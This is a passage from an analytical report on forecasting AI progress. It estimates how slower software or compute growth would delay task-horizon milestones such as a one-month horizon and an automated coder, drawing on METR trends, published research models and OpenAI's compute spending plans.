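uplift − 1 = (X / X₅₀)^v

This has the same form as the power law for the time horizon, with v in place of γ, so the growth identity applies and (uplift − 1) grows at v × (g_C + g_A). If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, software progress is 4.7-fold a year at the fastest automation rate in Kwa's range and 44-fold at the middle of the range. The comparison is loose because coding uplift probably grows faster than uplift across all of research. Still, a straight-line trend in uplift has as many possible explanations as a straight-line trend in horizons.

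The full model avoids this by fitting the uplift trend to effective compute. The model uses three settings to describe how AI takes over coding. Current uplift determines the first, and the second is how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty. Given those two, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) determines the third, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The revenue method fits the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect this growth to slow, so they use fivefold to sevenfold a year.

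They also corrected how they set b. Earlier versions matched the observed horizon trend to the growth in effective compute that human researchers would have produced without AI. Actual growth is now faster because AI helps with the research, so each doubling of the horizon took more effective compute than the model assumed, and the forecast was too early. At Lifland's December estimate of the uplift from AI, the error was only about 5%, but it grows as AI does more of the research.

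All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. He chose his settings before seeing the results, whereas Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. But besides sharing authors, the methods all estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then use the same equations for software and compute to project when developers will have it. If software progress slows more than those equations predict, all three dates will be too early. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

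Since August the forecasts have been conditional on AI developers moving as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns. The group also judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the group's model, full automation of coding comes before an intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates itself. The new date therefore implies an automated coder by the end of 2027, close to the original scenario and at least several months before Kokotajlo's April median.

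## What happens if software progress slows

Slower software progress would delay every forecast described so far, but by very different amounts. In the simplest case, researchers run short of new ideas while developers keep buying chips at the same rate as before.

### Software slows but compute does not

The growth identity gives the effect of slower software progress on METR's trend. The calculation uses the values behind the 3.5-fold estimate: γ = 0.454, training compute growth of 1.43 a year and software growth of 1.265 a year. The results are illustrative, not a forecast.

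If software growth halves: 0.454 × (1.43 + 0.63) = 0.935 a year, a doubling time of about 271 days

If software stops improving: 0.454 × 1.43 = 0.649 a year, a doubling time of about 390 days

The original doubling time of the task horizon was 207 days. Without new methods, the horizon would still double about every 13 months, because larger training runs lengthen it.

OpenAI's o3 was six and a half doublings short of a one-month horizon when it came out in April 2025. If software growth had halved that day, AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2030 instead of late 2028. If software had stopped improving, the date would be spring 2032. A slowdown that began two years later would delay the date less, because more than half of the doublings would already be complete. AI would then reach one month in mid-2029 if software growth halved, or mid-2030 if it stopped.

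These delays depend on how much software contributed to the trend. At the low end of the 95% interval for the software rate, software accounted for 32% of horizon growth, and without it the doubling time would lengthen to about 304 days. At the high end, software accounted for 72%, and the doubling time would lengthen to about 730 days.

The cause of past growth matters even more for the steeper trend since 2023. A doubling time of about four months could reflect either very fast software progress or a higher elasticity, and these explanations predict different losses of growth if software progress slows.

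| Explanation of the four-month trend | Doubling time now | Software growth halves | Software stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves 23-fold a year, γ = 0.454 | 122 days | 186 days | 390 days |
| Software improves 3.5-fold a year, γ = 0.77 | 122 days | 159 days | 230 days |

Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, was 3.8 doublings short of a one-month horizon. At one doubling every four months, closing that gap would take 15 months. Without further software progress, it would take about four years if fast software progress drove the four-month trend, or 2.4 years if a higher γ did.

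### The same slowdown on a superexponential curve

On the curves that Lifland and Jurkovic used, a horizon of ten work-years is 37 months of progress away if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 73 months away if every doubling takes the same time. With software supplying half of that progress, each calendar month brings three quarters of a month of progress if software growth halves, and half a month if it stops. The table does not account for AI speeding up research.

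| Software growth | 10% less per doubling | Constant doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37 months | 73 months |
| Halved | 49 months | 98 months |
| Stopped | 74 months | 147 months |

Both forecasts lengthen by the same proportion, either a third or a factor of two depending on the size of the slowdown, because slower software progress changes only how fast developers move along each curve. The superexponential forecast was shorter to begin with, so its delay in months is about half as long. Halving software growth delays the superexponential forecast by 12 months and the exponential forecast by 24.

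The gap widens if the slowdown comes later. After 24 months at full pace, the superexponential forecast has 13 months of progress left and the exponential one has 49. Halving software growth at that point adds 4 months to the superexponential forecast and 16 to the exponential one.

Lifland and Jurkovic built a slowdown of this kind into their second method, which is based on RE-Bench. They halved the human-driven rate of research progress from about 2028 and the pace of compute scaling from 2029. Applying that schedule to the two horizon curves, starting in March 2025, delays the superexponential forecast by about a month and the exponential one by almost three years. A forecaster who expects superexponential growth therefore has less reason to worry about slower software progress, provided the 10% figure is roughly right.

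### When compute slows, software may follow

So far compute and software have been separate inputs. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use the same chips as training. Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a law, using a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

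g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If methods improve too fast for the available experiments, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and g_A falls. If they improve too slowly, g_A rises. It settles where the two grow at the same rate, which is where

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Software growth therefore ends up proportional to the growth of experiment compute, whatever its starting point. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, the growth identity becomes

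g_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Dividing software's growth rate of 1.265 by compute's growth rate of 1.43 gives a λ/β of about 0.88. Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

They estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows this fast, and somewhat longer after a slowdown. Suppose λ is 1 and compute growth suddenly halves. The doubling time immediately rises from 207 days to 282 because training runs grow more slowly. Software progress then slows too, and the doubling time reaches about 359 days after a year on its way to 414. If software progress were independent of compute, the doubling time would stay at 282 days.

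The law leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues chose it mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. Compute grew steadily over the years they study, so the data contain no slowdown that could test the law. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

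A developer can also shift some compute from experiments to training, which the simple version ignores by assuming that the two grow together. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer in that position could double the compute for its final run by cutting experiment compute by 11%. With λ/β at 0.95, this would lengthen the horizon by about 30%. This gain happens only once and is less than half a doubling of the horizon.

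Compute could also hold back software by another route. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case of methods that pay off only at large scale. In the notation used here,

effective compute = min(A, C) × C

Suppose C is 100 and A is 50, so effective compute is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000. Doubling A again adds nothing until the developer buys more training compute, so the horizon would stop growing even if researchers kept finding better methods.

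They also give a reason to doubt that this would last. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The evidence for strong scale-dependence among the models on METR's chart is also weak, so the law linking software to experiments seems the more serious concern.

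### A one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues used their law to forecast horizons from OpenAI's spending plans. They built a record of the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025 out of its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into calculations. The conversion involves guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and how busy it kept them. For the years to 2030 they took OpenAI's own spending projections, assuming that computing power per dollar improves at its past rate. After 2030 they held compute growth at its 2029–2030 rate. The forecast then follows from one formula:

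future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. It reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so it has more doublings left to complete when the slowdown starts. Delays are longer for longer tasks for the same reason, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability slips by only about two years.

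These dates imply very slow progress between the 50% and 80% milestones. On trend, the 80% milestone would arrive around 2030, so a seven-year delay puts it near 2037, four years after the 50% milestone. The two milestones are 2 to 2.6 doublings apart, so each doubling would take one and a half to two years, roughly a third of the old pace. If compute growth fell to a third but software kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be 320 days, compared with 621 under the law. The assumption that software slows along with compute therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the extra time per doubling.

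Whitfill and colleagues tested how much the forecast depends on leaving out researchers by adding them as a second input. They weight labour at 0.67 and experiment compute at 0.33, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because slower compute growth still directly reduces training runs.

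The result depends on how fast staff numbers grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold growth a year at leading AI companies between 2023 and 2025. With threefold growth and the compute rate used above, the cut would be about 36%. But a company that has to spend less on chips than it planned may also hire less. If hiring slows in step with compute, the cut is again the full 50%.

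In this variant, effective research labour, counting both people and AI, would have to grow about sevenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold to fully offset a halving of compute growth.

Another check allows γ to fall as models get larger. This fits the 30 Llama and Qwen data points only slightly better, but it lengthens the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. With falling returns, each further doubling takes a bigger increase in effective compute, so more of the required growth comes after compute growth slows.

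Whitfill and colleagues describe their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns fall and an upper bound if returns rise. Forecasters who expect superexponential growth believe returns rise. Whether γ rises or falls matters more here than most of the disagreement about the rate of software progress.

### Newer compute plans

The spending projections in this forecast came from a September 2025 article in The Information, *OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem*. OpenAI's plans have grown a lot since then. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a projection of $750 billion. A company presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said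 $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that the February and July totals may cover different things.

The law depends on growth, so a larger total helps only as far as it keeps spending rising quickly for longer. If the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion raised each year's available compute by the same 43%, the horizon would be about 36% longer, or 0.44 of a doubling. At one and a half to two years per doubling, that would bring a milestone forward by 8 to 11 months.

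The $856 billion in the newer plans is 2.4 times the $350 billion in the original headline. On a generous reading, that increase might move the date for a one-month task horizon from 2033 to about 2031. The reading is generous because some of the money will pay for running models for customers, which adds nothing to training or experiments. The newer plans therefore weaken the forecast of a long delay but don't remove it.

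OpenAI may also build less than it plans. After several candidates who wanted limits on data centres won in the November 2026 midterm elections, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some projects might face delays (The Business Times, *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*). Local opposition had disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

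OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building data centers, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that spending surged in the second half of the year and that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Revenue growth on that scale would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a general slowdown in computing growth does not seem to have started.

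### Whether AI can make up the difference

AI that does research could raise software growth even while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that extra labour of any kind adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

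Their answer multiplies three quantities:

1. The growth in software that comes from a given growth in research effort. They set this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of index points gained when effective compute rises 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, which requires one more index point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

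Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period did not show a clear benefit from AI in engineering. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

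Making up for a slowdown takes less than self-sustaining progress. Let φ be the second quantity times the third, so that φ measures the strength of the feedback from AI to research. Research effort then grows with its ordinary inputs, plus φ times the growth of effective compute:

g_A = g_inputs + φ × (g_A + g_C)

Solving for software growth gives

g_A = (g_inputs + φ × g_C) / (1 − φ)

Suppose staff, experiment compute and training compute all used to triple every year, φ was zero during the years of the 207-day trend, and the growth rate of every input now halves. The table shows the horizon's doubling time once software growth has settled at its new rate, for different estimates of how much AI has raised research productivity over those 16 index points.

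| Productivity with AI | Gain per index point | φ | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 0% | 0 | 414 days |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 357 days |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 297 days |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 181 days |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 times come from METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers, and the gain of 4 times comes from Anthropic's staff. A gain of about 3.4 times would keep the doubling time at 207 days. AI would recover between a sixth and two fifths of the lost growth with METR's figures, and all of it with Anthropic's.

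There are good reasons to distrust the bottom row. With φ at 0.56 and no slowdown, the same formula gives software progress of about 50-fold a year, more than twice what the four-month trend implies even if γ has not changed. Staff reports about their own work also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because people's labour is only one of its inputs. Finally, φ may fall just when it matters most, because if experiment compute becomes scarce while AI labour is plentiful, more capable AI spends more of its time waiting for experiments.

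The offset in the table also comes from φ rising above zero, which can happen only while AI is taking on more of the research. Once φ is constant and below 1, a further halving of input growth halves software growth again. AI's contribution has to keep getting stronger to cancel a continuing slowdown in compute.

In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide how AI would combine with a human workforce that grows more slowly. For example, if software progress is running at four times the normal pace and AI multiplies what people do, halving the human contribution cuts the pace to 2. If AI's work simply adds to theirs, only the human part shrinks, from 1 to 0.5, and the pace falls to 3.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two results, which is about 2.6 in this example.

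### What the 2026 measurements support

The companies' own figures for 2026 show increases but are hard to translate into software growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but code is an input to research, and much of it may matter little. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This measure is more useful for forecasting because choosing experiments well saves experiment compute.

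OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The figure is a much better measure of how quickly OpenAI's staff took up coding agents than of what the agents have achieved.

METR tested research ability more directly by asking AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train fastest. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours, or $2,500. The Decoder reports that six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend and started from a version that people had already optimised heavily. They made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress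 levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than that of people given more money. The test used one small model that many people had already tuned, so agents might find more improvements in a new system. Still, the result suggests that buying more AI labour would not by itself keep software improving at the old rate.

AI might also speed up software progress only for a while. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper makes training as a whole about 1.8 times cheaper. Making it free would only halve the total cost. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

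Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration could be limited to coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check. METR's tasks are mostly of this kind. AI could therefore keep METR's horizon on its previous trend while progress towards AGI slowed, which would make the trend a worse guide to AGI.

In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration very loose. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any possible bottleneck and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters outside the companies were more sceptical in August 2025, when the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. On present evidence, AI probably offsets part of a compute slowdown, but whether it offsets all of it depends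 on a productivity figure that nobody has measured well.

### Why the trend line would show it late

A software slowdown would at first hardly move a trend line fitted against release dates, because most of the points would come from before it began. If models were spread evenly over time, the fitted slope would reflect a fraction x²(3 − 2x) of the change in the underlying slope, where x is the fraction of the period after the slowdown began.

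If a trend starts in 2019 and software growth halves at the beginning of 2027, the true doubling time rises from 207 days to 271. A year later, x, the share of the trend that falls after the slowdown, is one ninth. The fit reflects only about 3% of the change, so the fitted doubling time is 209 days. After two years it is 212. Even if software stopped improving altogether, the fitted doubling time would be only 218 days after two years, well inside METR's original interval of 166 to 240.

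A fit that starts in 2024 reacts faster, but still slowly. If the doubling time were 122 days until 2027 and then rose to 186, a year later the fit would give about 129 days. Real charts have more models in recent years than this calculation assumes, so an actual fit would respond somewhat sooner.

Individual horizons are too noisy for forecasters to detect a slowdown from the newest models alone. On the 207-day trend, a year of halved software growth would leave the horizon about 25% shorter than expected. By comparison, METR's March 2026 correction shifted recent horizons by up to 20%, and excluding METR's published tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The shortfall would take about 2.4 years to reach a factor of two, and by then METR's tasks might be too short to measure it. Developers also need time to train and release models, so methods found before the slowdown would keep appearing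 in new products for months.

A bend in the line would not show its cause either, since a fall in γ, slower compute growth or the end of a one-off gain from reinforcement learning could each produce one. Calculating software growth from the identity requires dividing by 0.454, which magnifies every error. A horizon estimate that is 20% too high makes software look 1.5 times better than it is, while a year of halved software growth leaves software only 1.9 times worse than it would otherwise have been. The calculation also depends on estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as uncertain for models since 2024.

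If the law of Whitfill and colleagues is roughly right, software growth follows experiment compute within months, so a forecaster who tracked chips and staff could lower the forecast before new models showed the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey in which managers at AI companies estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would indicate how much software progress depends on chips, which is the main factor in whether the doubling time is 282 or 414 days after compute growth halves.

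Superexponential growth could hide a slowdown in software progress. If software supplies half of progress and its growth halves, the first doubling on the 10% curve takes 6 months instead of 4.5. Each later doubling still takes 10% less time than the one before, so the fourth takes 4.4 months. A forecaster who looked only at doubling times would see a brief slowdown followed by a return to the old pace.
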